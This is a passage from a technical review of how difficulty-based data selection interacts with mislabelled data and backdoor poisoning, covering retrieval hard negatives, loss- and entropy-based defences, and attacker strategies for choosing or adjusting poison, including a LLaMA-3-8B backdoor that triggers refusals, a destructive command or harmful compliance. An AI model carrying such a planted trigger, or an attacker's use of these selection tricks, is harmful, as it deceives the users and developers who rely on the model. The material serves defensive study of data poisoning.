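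Each run began with 20 correct labels and continued until it had 120 labels in total. When all the labels were correct, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on average over the run. It still beat random choice on average on all three datasets at error rates up to 30%, whether errors were random or concentrated on difficult examples. Concentrated errors reduced this advantage more than random errors did on a breast-cancer dataset, by about one percentage point at most of the error rates, but they did not reduce it more on the other two datasets.

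Uy then raised the rate of random errors until uncertainty sampling acquired about as many wrong labels as it had with concentrated errors. Concentrated errors then did no reliably greater harm. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, they did less harm at two error rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. At least for simple models, the number of wrong labels seems to matter more than how close they are to the boundary, although the experiment may have missed a difference. The 20 trusted labels at the start may also have protected the selector from early mistakes.

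On the telescope data, uncertainty sampling did harm even when the labels were correct. It improved the average accuracy over the two categories by 1.1 points, but when the classifier had to keep false alarms below 10%, its detection rate for real signals was 9.2 points lower than after random selection. Selection can appear harmless or useful on one measure while worsening another that matters more to the user.

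### Hard negatives in text retrieval

A dense retrieval model searches text by turning the query and every passage into vectors and returning the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Each training example contains a query, at least one passage that answers it, and several negatives, which are passages that supposedly do not. Training moves the query's vector closer to the right passage's vector and away from those of the negatives.

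Random negatives soon become too easy because most passages are unrelated to the query. Developers therefore use hard negatives, which they usually find by running a search and taking the highest-ranked passages that nobody has labelled as relevant. This is difficulty-based selection, with the retrieval score measuring difficulty. Like loss, this measure depends on the label, because a high-ranked passage is difficult only if it is treated as a negative.

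The labels in MS MARCO, a large dataset of web search queries, are incomplete. Assessors saw a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones, and every other passage in the collection counts as irrelevant by default. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) explains that hard negatives are more likely than other negatives to be relevant passages without a label, known as false negatives, because they are the top results of a search for relevant passages.

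The usual training loss increases the effect. It converts the similarity scores into probabilities and pushes each negative away from the query in proportion to its probability. A false negative with a 45% probability therefore gets 45 times the push of an unrelated passage with a probability of 1%, and the model learns to score text that answers the query lower.

*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often false negatives occur in a public training collection. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, read each query with its right answers and hard negatives and flagged possible false negatives. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then checked the flagged cases. The table gives the share of queries for which GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative, computed from the paper's counts.

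| Training dataset | Queries | Average hard negatives per query | Queries with a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 485,823 | 25 | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 (finance) | 5,500 | 15 | 33% |
| NQ (general questions) | 58,568 | 98.5 | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 29,096 | 20 | 12% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 84,516 | 20 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 19.7 | 3% |

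The paper's text gives a maximum of 56% for MS MARCO, which does not match the paper's counts. The counts are probably right, because they reproduce another figure in the text, MS MARCO's 91.6% share of all affected queries.

The share of passages that are false negatives is much lower than the share of affected queries. The models found only one false negative in 58% of the affected queries and two in 19%. For MS MARCO, this suggests that between 4% and 7% of the hard negatives were false.

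That can still be an enormous concentration. Thakur and colleagues did not report the rate among random negatives, so the enrichment factor is unknown. If, hypothetically, 50 passages in a collection of a million answer a query, a random negative has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being false. A 5% rate among the hard negatives would then mean an enrichment factor of 1,000. A factor this high is possible because a search is designed to find relevant passages and keeps only a few dozen from the collection.

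The measured rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini flagged 81% of the MS MARCO queries, and the stronger GPT-4o cut this to 67%. On 670 query-passage pairs that people also judged, GPT-4o's agreement with the human judges was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It sometimes accepted passages that were on the right subject but didn't answer the query. For example, one query asked which of two named magazines was about food, and the model accepted an article about a different food magazine. Some MS MARCO queries were also so vague that many passages could reasonably count as answers.

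#### Effect on search quality

Thakur and colleagues trained two retrieval models, E5 and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, on different versions of the data. They measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results. The table gives averages over 16 test datasets, then over the seven whose subjects were not in the training data.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5, all / unfamiliar | Qwen2.5-7B, all / unfamiliar |
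|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.508 / 0.425 | 0.504 / 0.441 |
| Whole query discarded | 0.506 / 0.423 | not tested |
| False negatives removed | 0.511 / 0.431 | 0.502 / 0.433 |
| False negatives relabelled as right answers | 0.515 / 0.445 | 0.518 / 0.454 |

Relabelling helped both models, especially on unfamiliar subjects. But removing the false negatives hardly helped E5 and slightly hurt Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the benefit of relabelling therefore seems to come from the additional right answers, and the false negatives may have done little harm in these models. Even with a very high enrichment factor, the damage can be modest when the bad examples remain a small share of the training set.

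Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether unfiltered hard negatives harm a model. In *RocketQA* (2020), they made the model much worse. Its accuracy improved when the developers kept only the passages that a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the query and passage together, confidently judged irrelevant. In *Condenser* (2021), a different model and an ordinary BERT model both improved with unfiltered hard negatives. Condenser's developers suggest that their retriever had found better negatives. They also note that filtering with a cross-encoder takes thousands of times as much computation as finding the hard negatives.

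A cross-encoder meant to catch false negatives can make the same labeling errors itself. Thakur and colleagues used six existing cross-encoders to rank the hard negatives and measured what share of the top places went to false negatives that GPT-4o had confirmed. The best reached 53% on the finance questions and 64% on HotpotQA. The researchers suspect that these models had trained on the same faulty datasets.

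*ARHN* (2026), a paper on relabelling hard negatives with open-source language models, still describes false negatives as a persistent source of noise. It attributes them to incomplete annotation and to how dataset builders choose which passages assessors see.

### Selection rules that developers have published

Developers of retrieval models have responded with rules that limit how hard a negative may be. Thakur and colleagues describe one from a 2024 paper on Nvidia's NV-Retriever model. The rule discards a candidate negative if its relevance score is above 95% of the score of the answer labelled correct. If that answer scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76, so a passage at 0.78 is discarded and one at 0.70 is kept. Thakur and colleagues object that a single percentage ignores differences between queries. When the labelled answer is a poor match and scores only 0.40, the rule also discards every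 useful negative above 0.38.

Another method, SimANS, selects negatives that rank close to the right answer but are neither too similar to the query nor too different from it. Its developers found that such negatives are more informative and less likely to be false. Both rules resemble the advice from the pruning experiments to keep hard examples but drop the hardest.

Google's papers on its Gecko and Gemini embedding models describe using a language model to relabel the right answers and find better hard negatives. According to Thakur and colleagues, these papers do not analyse how well the relabelling worked, and Google has not released the training data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many passages were mislabelled before or after the relabelling.

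Many developers train on the same datasets. Thakur and colleagues took their datasets from the public collection used to train the BGE retrieval models, and they list E5-Mistral, NV-Embed and several other popular models trained on many of the same ones. So a false negative in MS MARCO can affect models from companies that never ran the original search, unless each company filters it out.

A developer's selection rule is not enough to determine how much bad data remained after filtering. Suppose that a filter that removes easy problems, like the one used for ZAYA1-8B, removes 600 of 1,000 reasoning problems, and that all 600 have correct reference answers. If 20 of the original problems had wrong reference answers, the filter raises their share from 2% to 5%, but if none did, it does no harm of this kind. An upper limit on difficulty would change the result again, because a problem with a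 wrong reference answer often looks impossible.

To measure the effect, developers would need to check the labels in two samples, one from the data they selected and one drawn at random from the same pool. This would cost far less than training. With 500 examples in each sample, an error rate of 10% in the selected data against 5% in the random sample would be a much larger difference than chance alone usually produces. Hachey and colleagues made essentially this comparison in 2005 with 1,000 sentences and two annotators.

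## How backdoored examples score when nobody targets the selector

In a typical dirty-label attack, hundreds or thousands of images have the same trigger and target label. A network can fit them all by learning one simple rule, whereas it has to memorise each random wrong label separately. Once the network has learned the rule, the images count as easy, and a selector that keeps difficult examples leaves most of them out. This protection weakens if the network learns the trigger slowly, or if the selector scores the images at the wrong time.

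### Scores before and after the network learns the trigger

Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured square to a sharp photograph of a dog and labels the image "cat". The table shows how a classifier that is good at clean photographs would score this image while learning the trigger.

| Stage | Probability of "cat" | Loss | EL2N | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger not learned | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.40 | 0.06 |
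| Trigger partly learned | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Trigger learned | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

At first the image scores like any other mislabelled photograph. Entropy peaks while the trigger and the dog favour different labels. Once the network has learned the trigger, all three scores are low. If a network trains only on clean data, the image's scores stay as they are in the first row. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) bases a defence on this fact. The defence searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other.

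In a clean-label attack, the poisoned image has a correct label, so it does not start with the high loss that a wrong label causes. It may still be harder than average, because some of these attacks distort the image to make its true subject less recognisable.

Timing matters most for selectors that score each batch with the current model. Ranking by loss would favour dirty-label poison at the start of training, so the network would learn the trigger. The selector would then skip the poison until the network began to forget the trigger. At that point the losses on the poison would rise, and the selector would pick some of it again. A backdoor might therefore persist even if poison made up only a small share of the batches on average. Pruning the dataset beforehand avoids this cycle because the final network trains from scratch on a fixed subset.

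A trigger should affect reducible loss as any other systematic error does, although Mindermann and colleagues did not test backdoors. With a clean reference model, the dog labelled "cat" has a reducible loss of about 0 before the main model learns the trigger and −4.6 afterwards, so the selector rejects it at both stages. With a reference model that has learned the trigger, the image's reducible loss starts at about 4.6, near the top of the ranking.

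### The fast fall in loss

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly a network learns clean and backdoored images. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The other three, two of which work by changing the network's internal representation of an image, took longer.

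The loss fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and when more of the dataset was poisoned. Li and colleagues argue that this is a basic weakness of backdoors, because an attacker wants a trigger that works with few poisoned examples, and such a trigger has to be easy to learn.

Discarding the low-loss images early in training does not work well enough. Some poisoned images still have a high loss even when the average loss of poisoned images is low, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. If the developer waits longer, many clean images also have a low loss.

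Li and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to keep the two groups apart. For the first 20 passes, the network minimises

sign(loss − γ) · loss,

with γ set to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the given label. When the loss on an image falls below γ, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images hover around the threshold, while the network learns the poisoned ones so quickly that they drop well below it. The software then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. After 60 more passes of ordinary training, it spends the last 20 passes raising the loss on the images it set aside, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label.

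Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, unlearning this 1% of the images reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. So few images were enough because the poisoned images shared a target label, so unlearning some of them weakened the whole backdoor. The method worked less well against some attacks, including one that combines features of ordinary images and still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

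#### Poisoned images that keep a high loss

Even when poisoned examples have a low average loss, a selector may not reduce their share of the data, because selection depends on the upper tail of the scores. Zeng and colleagues tested a selector that keeps the 100 highest-loss images in each CIFAR-10 category after five training passes. A simple dirty-label backdoor poisoned a third of the images labelled as the target category. A third of the 100 images selected from that category were also poisoned, so *E* was about 1.

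This selection was very strict, since each category has 5,000 images before any poisoning. The network had probably not yet learned to respond to the trigger in some of the poisoned images, so these had the extremely high losses of ordinary mislabelled images. With a clean-label backdoor called Narcissus, the same rule raised the poisoned share from 10% to 18%, an *E* of 1.8, which is close to the 1.9 it produced for deliberately flipped labels.

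Poisoned examples can also still have high loss after much longer training. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) tested the loss-based isolation step from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* on CIFAR-10. Averaged over seven attacks, the step caught 90.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the clean ones.

For an attack that blends a faint picture into each image, the step caught 87.7% of 2,500 poisoned images and missed 308. If a developer discarded everything the step flagged, about 0.65% of the remaining images would be poisoned, compared with 5% at the start. *E* would be 0.13, but the attack might still succeed. In Li and colleagues' tests, four of six attacks had a success rate of nearly 100% when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned. However, the missed images may be less effective at implanting the trigger than typical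 poisoned images, because they were harder for the network to learn.

### Entropy accumulated over training

The most direct evidence that difficulty-based selection dilutes backdoors comes from *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026). A coreset is a subset chosen to stand in for the whole dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger first applied existing selectors to a version of CIFAR-10 in which 5% of the images had a false label and a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended in.

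Selecting the images with the highest entropy, the smallest margin or the least confident prediction produced subsets with less than 5% poison. Selection by loss-based scores also tended to exclude it. Networks trained on subsets chosen by EL2N had an attack success rate of between 2% and 6%, even though some poison remained, although EL2N does concentrate random wrong labels. A selector designed to cover every part of the dataset did worse because it was more likely to include the poisoned images.

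The uncertainty scores were unreliable when Zhao and Wressnegger took them from a single pass. The poisoned share of the subset varied greatly between passes and was often large. The problem grew towards the end of training, when the network was confident about most clean images too and the gap between clean and poisoned scores had shrunk.

Averaging over many passes makes the score more stable. Cumulative entropy is

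score(x) = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(x),

where *T* is the number of passes and *H*ₜ(x) is the entropy of the prediction for image *x* after pass *t*, rescaled so that the lowest value in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. A poisoned image may have a high entropy for a few passes, but a difficult clean image has one for much longer. In subsets of 40% of the data, averaging brought the poisoned share close to zero for entropy and margin. It did not do so for least confidence.

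Averaging alone was not enough to stop WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a pattern. Selection by EL2N also failed against it. With cumulative entropy, attack success was low when the subset contained 40% of the data but relatively high at 50%, because a larger subset extends further down the ranking, where the poisoned examples are.

Zhao and Wressnegger therefore added two steps. They first train the network on all the data for ten passes, which gives it time to learn slower triggers. These passes also determine the size of the subset, with the average entropy of the correctly classified images as the cutoff. Over the next 40 passes, they alternate ordinary training with an "unlearning" step, which trains the network towards a nearly even prediction for images with above-average entropy. With ten categories, the target is 0.19 for the labelled category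 and 0.09 for each of the others. Most of these images are clean, so raising their entropy widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones. Finally, they train a network from scratch on the selected subset.

The table shows the results for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack poisoned 5% of the dataset, and without a defence each had a success rate of at least 95%. The subsets contained 54% to 58% of the images.

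| Attack | Trigger | Poison left in subset | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small coloured square | 0.00% | 1.0% |
| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 0.00% | 0.8% |
| CLB | Clean-label attack with distorted images | 0.00% | 0.9% |
| IAB | Different pattern for each image | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern, different for each image | 0.00% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.20% | 0.9% |
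| LF | Low-frequency pattern | 0.19% | 3.0% |
| A-Blend | Random parts of a faint picture | 0.54% | 5.7% |

The backdoor attacks had an average success rate of 1.84%. Accuracy on clean images averaged 94.4%, the same as with ordinary training on the whole poisoned dataset. Roughly 150 of A-Blend's 2,500 poisoned images (6%) survived selection, compared with about 2% for WaNet and LF. Even for A-Blend, the enrichment factor was only about 0.11.

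Slower learning probably explains why more of these three attacks' images got into the subset. Zhao and Wressnegger note that networks take longer to learn stealthier backdoors. In A-Blend, for example, half of the trigger is masked at random in each training image, so the network never trains on one fixed pattern. A lower contamination rate also slows learning. When 1% of the images were poisoned, slightly more of them were selected, although attack success stayed below 5%.

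These results apply to the whole procedure, including an unlearning step that ordinary selectors do not have. A developer who ranks images once by entropy or EL2N should expect some dilution but much less protection. The experiments also used small images, and Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

#### Tests against attackers who know the method

The paper's appendix tests several attackers who know how the selection works. One puts the trigger on the images with the highest cumulative entropy, so that the poisoned images are difficult for other reasons too. This raised attack success after selection to 11.7% for A-Blend, 8.2% for LF and 6.4% for WaNet. Attack success was below 4% for the other four attacks.

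A more elaborate version begins by poisoning half of the dataset. It repeatedly trains a network and restores the poisoned images with the lowest scores, until only 5% of the dataset is still poisoned. The two attacks tested, Blend and WaNet, succeeded at most 3.2% of the time. Taking all the poisoned images from one category or dividing them among four triggers also had little effect.

Another attacker publishes a dataset that contains only the most informative half of CIFAR-10, with poison added, so the selector has few redundant images to discard. It kept about three quarters of the images, and accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. With WaNet, 1.4% of the selected images were poisoned and the attack succeeded 4.4% of the time.

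In the strongest test, some of the poisoned images had random labels, so the trigger predicted the label less reliably and the network stayed uncertain for longer. When half of the poisoned images had random labels, the success rate after selection was 30% for IAB and 24% for LF. Those random labels also weakened IAB without any defence, reducing its success rate from nearly 100% to 71%. When a tenth of the poisoned images had random labels, the highest success rate after selection was 13.9%, for A-Blend.

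None of these attackers optimised the trigger to keep the network uncertain, so the tests do not cover poison designed to score as difficult.

### The small-loss rule and backdoors

The small-loss rule removes most wrong labels because networks learn them late, but it tends to keep backdoored examples, which networks learn early. Li and colleagues measured this after 20 passes of ordinary training on datasets in which 10% of the images contained the BadNets trigger. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, 26% were poisoned in CIFAR-10, 21% in a subset of ImageNet and 89% in GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. With their modified objective, the share was 100% on all three datasets. This is useful for a defence that looks for poison, but a developer who treated the same images as the cleanest in the dataset would have selected only poisoned ones.

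A defence called DBD treats low-loss images as clean. It applies a loss function designed for noisy labels, trusts the labels of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, and uses the other half without labels. In an earlier paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) measured how much poison ended up in the trusted half. The table gives the enrichment factor *E* for five attacks that each poisoned 10% of the dataset. With a budget of 50%, *E* cannot exceed 2. The Trojan attack adds a small optimised pattern in the corner of the image.

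| Dataset and network | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | IAB | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| GTSRB, small network | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| GTSRB, larger network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the supposedly clean half contained nearly all the poison, and every attack succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. On GTSRB with the larger network, the same rule removed almost all of the poison for three of the five attacks.

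DBD's design helps explain this variation. It first trains the network for 1,000 passes without labels, so that the network groups images by what they show, and then trains only the final layer for ten passes with labels. If this works as intended, the network still represents a dog with a trigger as a dog. In a dirty-label attack, the label "cat" then gives that image a high loss, and the small-loss rule removes it. If the network has learned to recognise the trigger during the first stage, or the clean images are too hard to learn in ten passes, the poisoned images have lower loss than the clean ones and the rule keeps them.

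#### How cleanly the losses separate

In the same 2025 paper, Zhao and Wressnegger found that ordinary training does not completely separate poisoned images from clean ones. In CIFAR-10 with 10% Blend poison, most of the poisoned images had a low loss by the end of training, but so did some clean ones, so no single loss cutoff could separate them precisely.

The HARVEY method trains a network to learn the backdoor as well as possible. It starts with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poison than the full dataset. The network trains on those images and unlearns the rest, then scores the whole dataset again. After 20 rounds, the network responds strongly to the trigger and is bad at recognising most clean images, so the loss is low on poisoned images and high on most clean ones.

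HARVEY measures this with a loss proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the label. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has a fixed maximum, so the method can always put the cutoff halfway, at a probability of 50%. Both losses fall as *p* rises, so for a given network they rank the images in the same order. Replacing cross-entropy with this loss makes it easier to choose a cutoff but would not affect a selector that keeps a fixed fraction of the data.

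Clean images from the target category are the hardest to separate from poisoned ones, because the backdoored network also predicts that category for them. HARVEY uses the network from the first round to recover some of them. With the larger network on CIFAR-10, it found 99.7% of the poison on average across six attacks, but about a third of the images it removed were clean. Attack success averaged 0.85%.

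Triggers that the network learns more slowly were again the exception. In their 2026 paper, Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on two attacks that the earlier paper had not included. A-Blend succeeded 75% of the time and LF 40%, though the results for LF varied widely between runs. A low loss is therefore good evidence of an ordinary backdoor only if the network learns the trigger much faster than the rest of the data.

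#### Defending against both problems

A developer who selects data by loss alone has to keep more of one kind of bad data to remove more of the other. Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 500 with random wrong labels and 500 with a backdoor that the network has already learned. If the 6,000 images with the lowest loss include 50 of the mislabelled images and 475 of the backdoored ones, the other 4,000 include 450 mislabelled images and 25 backdoored ones.

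| Images kept | Wrong labels | *E* for wrong labels | Backdoored images | *E* for backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 with the lowest loss | 50 | 0.2 | 475 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 with the highest loss | 450 | 2.3 | 25 | 0.1 |

Discarding both the easiest and the hardest images, as Paul and colleagues suggest for pruning, could reduce both problems, but the remaining images would still include triggers that the network learns slowly and some of the wrong labels that it learns early.

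Switching from loss to cumulative entropy may not resolve the conflict either. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test their selector on ordinary label noise, but their adaptive tests suggest that random labels keep a network uncertain longer. If so, the selector would favour mislabelled images too. Chen and colleagues, whose defence checks for unusual activity inside the network as well as low loss, also leave label noise to future work.

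Checking images by hand catches some attacks much better than others. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional annotators to look for poison in sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the images with flipped labels and 11% of those with both a trigger and a false label. They missed more than 86% of the images that the attacker had altered but left correctly labeled. Manually checking the lowest-loss images could therefore catch many dirty-label backdoors, but would do little against clean-label ones.

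### Evidence from text

The evidence for language models is limited to classifiers. Zhao and Wressnegger tested their selector on BERT models that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. The attacker inserted the rare word "cf" into some training reviews and gave them all the same label. After selection, attack success was 4.9% and accuracy was 92.3%; with an existing text defence, attack success was 7.4%. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure instead of a word, attack success was 12.7% after selection and 10.0% with the existing defence.

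These results do not show that difficulty-based selection dilutes backdoors in models that write text. The BERT procedure scored each review over ten passes, after five passes of warm-up, whereas developers often fine-tune large language models for only a few passes. With fewer passes, the loss on the poison has less time to fall and there are fewer scores to average. The loss on a written answer is also usually averaged over all its words, so if the malicious part is one sentence in a long answer, learning the trigger may hardly change the example's score.

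## Attackers who use difficulty scores

Ordinary backdoor examples score as easy because networks learn their triggers quickly, but attackers can also use difficulty scores. Some use the scores to choose which examples to poison, so that a small amount of poison does more damage. Others adjust the poison until a selector is likely to pick it, which can make the share of poison much higher in the selected data than in the full dataset, instead of lower.

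### Choosing which examples to poison

Two studies appear to disagree about whether an attacker should poison examples that a model classifies with low or high confidence. In both, the attacker plants a dirty-label backdoor by supplying training data but does not control how the victim trains on it.

In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) favour uncertain examples, but they measure uncertainty by similarity rather than entropy. They use a pretrained network to measure how similar each image is to a copy that contains the trigger. The image and its copy have different labels, so the victim's network has to place a boundary between them. If the two are very similar, both must lie close to that boundary, where active learning would also look for uncertain examples.

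On CIFAR-10, poisoning the 500 images most similar to their triggered copies produced a stronger attack than poisoning the 500 least similar, but both did worse than poisoning 500 random images. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the most similar images. Choosing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images worked better than choosing 500 purely at random. This mixed rule beat random choice in all 72 combinations of trigger, network and image processing, and its average gain in attack success was between 4 and 8 percentage points for each of the four triggers.

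Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) favour confident examples in *Active Poisoning*. They studied brain-computer interfaces, which interpret electrical signals recorded from the scalp. Their attacker publishes poisoned recordings from several people, and a victim uses these to train a model for somebody new. They expected confident examples to work well because changing their labels should distort the decision boundary more. A trigger that can override a confident prediction should also override a less confident one.

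When the attacker poisoned 5% of the recordings, choosing the lowest-entropy ones instead of random ones raised average attack success from 82.8% to 91.2% on one network, from 68.1% to 86.6% on a second and from 27.0% to 46.1% on a third. Choosing varied, typical recordings without regard to confidence worked about as well on the first two networks and better on the third, where it reached 57.9%. A rule that combined confidence with variety did best of the four methods on all three networks. The advantage over random choice shrank as the attacker poisoned more recordings.

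The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies define uncertainty differently. If a model is 99% sure that a photograph shows a dog, the photograph has low entropy, and Jiang and colleagues would call it confident. Li and colleagues would call the same photograph uncertain if a faint trigger barely changed how the network represents it. The experiments also differ in data type, number of categories (two in the brain-signal experiments and at least ten in the image experiments) and amount of poison (5% against 1% or less). The main comparison in the brain-signal study did not include the most uncertain recordings, so it shows that confident examples beat random ones but not whether they beat uncertain ones.

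Li and colleagues also compared several rules on Tiny-ImageNet, with 1% of the images poisoned. The table gives attack success for three triggers.

| Images that receive the trigger | Blend | WaNet | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.4% | 81.3% | 76.4% |
| Hardest to classify | 88.2% | 84.3% | 79.2% |
| Prediction furthest from the target label | 91.3% | 84.7% | 80.6% |
| Found by a search based on forgetting | 92.9% | 87.7% | 83.8% |
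| Similar to their triggered copies, with variety | 94.8% | 89.3% | 86.1% |

Difficult images and images far from the target label both worked better than random ones, and the second group did slightly better. This gives some support to the brain-signal result, although distance from the target label is not the same as low entropy. The rule that picks the hardest images came from work on clean-label attacks with two categories, where it may have more effect. A clean-label image already fits its label, so the network is more likely to rely on the trigger when the subject is hard to recognise.

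Several of these rules require the attacker to first run the whole attack on their own model. Li and colleagues found that the chosen images lost some of their advantage when the victim used a different network, optimiser or form of image processing.

These experiments measure how strong the poison is once it is in the training set. They do not run the poisoned data through a difficulty-based selector before training, so they do not show how much of the stronger poison would survive selection. Zhao and Wressnegger did include a selector when they tested the trigger on high-entropy images, and the attacks mostly failed after selection.

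### Poison sets of equal size

Poisoned examples also affect one another, so an attacker who scores them one at a time may choose badly. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on data containing one of three backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples the attacker poisoned, with the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples held fixed.

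In the smaller experiments, the attacker added two to five poisoned examples to 100 or 200 clean ones. The table gives attack success in these experiments.

| How the attacker chose the set | Refusal (4 examples) | Command (5) | Compliance (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| At random, best of 1,500 sets | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Estimated effect of each example (a method called TRAK) | 37% | 57% | 0% |
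| Estimated effect of the whole set | 72% | 92% | 67% |

None of these rules chose examples by difficulty. The last one used a model trained on the results of earlier attacks to predict how well a whole set of examples would work. For the compliance backdoor, choosing examples by adding up their individual estimated effects worked worse than choosing at random.

The examples in one series of refusal sets interacted strongly. A set of two had an attack success rate of 0%, adding a third raised it to 33%, and adding a fourth raised it to 76%. Four copies of the best single example had no effect. If a selector dropped the fourth example, attack success would fall from 76% to 33% even though three quarters of the poison survived. Survival rate and enrichment factor can therefore be poor guides to harm when an attack depends on a few examples that work together. Tests with random poison can also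 make a model look much safer than it would be against a careful attacker.

The attacker must be able to fine-tune and test a model many times. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that one small-scale search costs roughly $75 to $150 in rented computing time. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B kept part of their advantage on nine other models. These sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for refusal and compliance, but on only four for the command backdoor.

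The effect also depended on how the victim trained the model. When the researchers doubled the clean data and computed each training step from the full dataset, attack success fell to 0%. With ordinary small batches, it still reached 71% in some runs. The researchers did not test the sets against defences that look for poison.

### Early attacks on active learning

Active learning gives an attacker a more direct use for difficulty scores, because anyone who can add inputs to the unlabelled pool can try to influence which ones the learner queries. The 2022 theory paper *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* describes the worst case, in which an adversary who has corrupted a fraction *r* of a pool of *N* examples may be able to make the learner's first *rN* queries all fall on corrupted examples. In a pool of a million examples with 0.5% corruption, the learner could request 5,000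 labels before reaching a clean example.

In *Adversarial Learning* (2017), Miller, Hu and colleagues review an early attack on a support vector machine trained with uncertainty sampling. The attacker added points close to the current decision boundary, choosing those that would lower accuracy most once labelled. Miller and colleagues object that this attacker knew the true distribution of the data and the exact classifier after every round, and that the demonstration used only two features. The attack also seemed to depend on the annotator mislabelling some of the points, whereas a real annotator might refuse to label an example that fits no category.

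Miller and colleagues found in experiments that an attacker could lower a support vector machine's accuracy even when all the labels were correct. Correctly labeled but unrepresentative points can mislead a classifier that learns from only a few examples.

In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) considered outsiders who want to plant a backdoor but have little or no access to the model. Such an attacker has to make the selector choose images containing the trigger and mislead the annotators who label them. Zhi and colleagues' 2025 attack doesn't need to mislead annotators, but it needs full access to the model.

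### Poison adjusted to look uncertain

In Zhi and colleagues' experiments, a developer uses active learning to adapt a trained classifier to new images that differ from its original training data. The attacker can read the model's parameters and alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but cannot change labels or the original training data.

For CIFAR-10, the pool was the 10,000 test images, distorted so that the model misclassified every one. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the pool, or 50 images, all from one target category. The selector chose 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds, so the developer had 1,000 images labeled in all.

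The attacker started with images for which the model's predictions were already uncertain and added a faint wave pattern as the trigger. In the "adjusted" version, the attacker also altered the images to raise the entropy of the model's predictions. The table gives averages over the ten possible target categories.

| Selector | Poison | Survival, first round | Survival, all rounds | *E*, all rounds | Attack success |
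|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not adjusted | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 14.6% |
| Random | adjusted | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.9 | 16.4% |
| Entropy | not adjusted | 23.8% | 29.1% | 2.9 | 29.7% |
| Entropy | adjusted | 89.4% | 89.4% | 8.9 | 43.7% |
| Margin | adjusted | 32.4% | 35.5% | 3.6 | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | adjusted | 95.8% | 95.8% | 9.6 | 48.2% |

With the adjusted poison, attack success was 16.4% under random selection and 43.7% under entropy sampling. The unadjusted poison reached 29.7% under entropy sampling, so adjusting the poison accounts for about half of the gap between the two selection methods.

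In the first round, entropy sampling picked 100 images, including about 45 of the 50 adjusted ones. About 45% of the batch was therefore poison, compared with 0.5% of the pool. The enrichment factor *E* was 89, close to the maximum of 100 for a 1% budget. Later rounds added almost only clean images, so about 45 of the 1,000 selected images were poisoned and *E* fell to 8.9.

The first round matters most because the attacker adjusts the images to suit the model at that point. Training on the first batch moves the decision boundary, so the model may no longer be uncertain about the same images.

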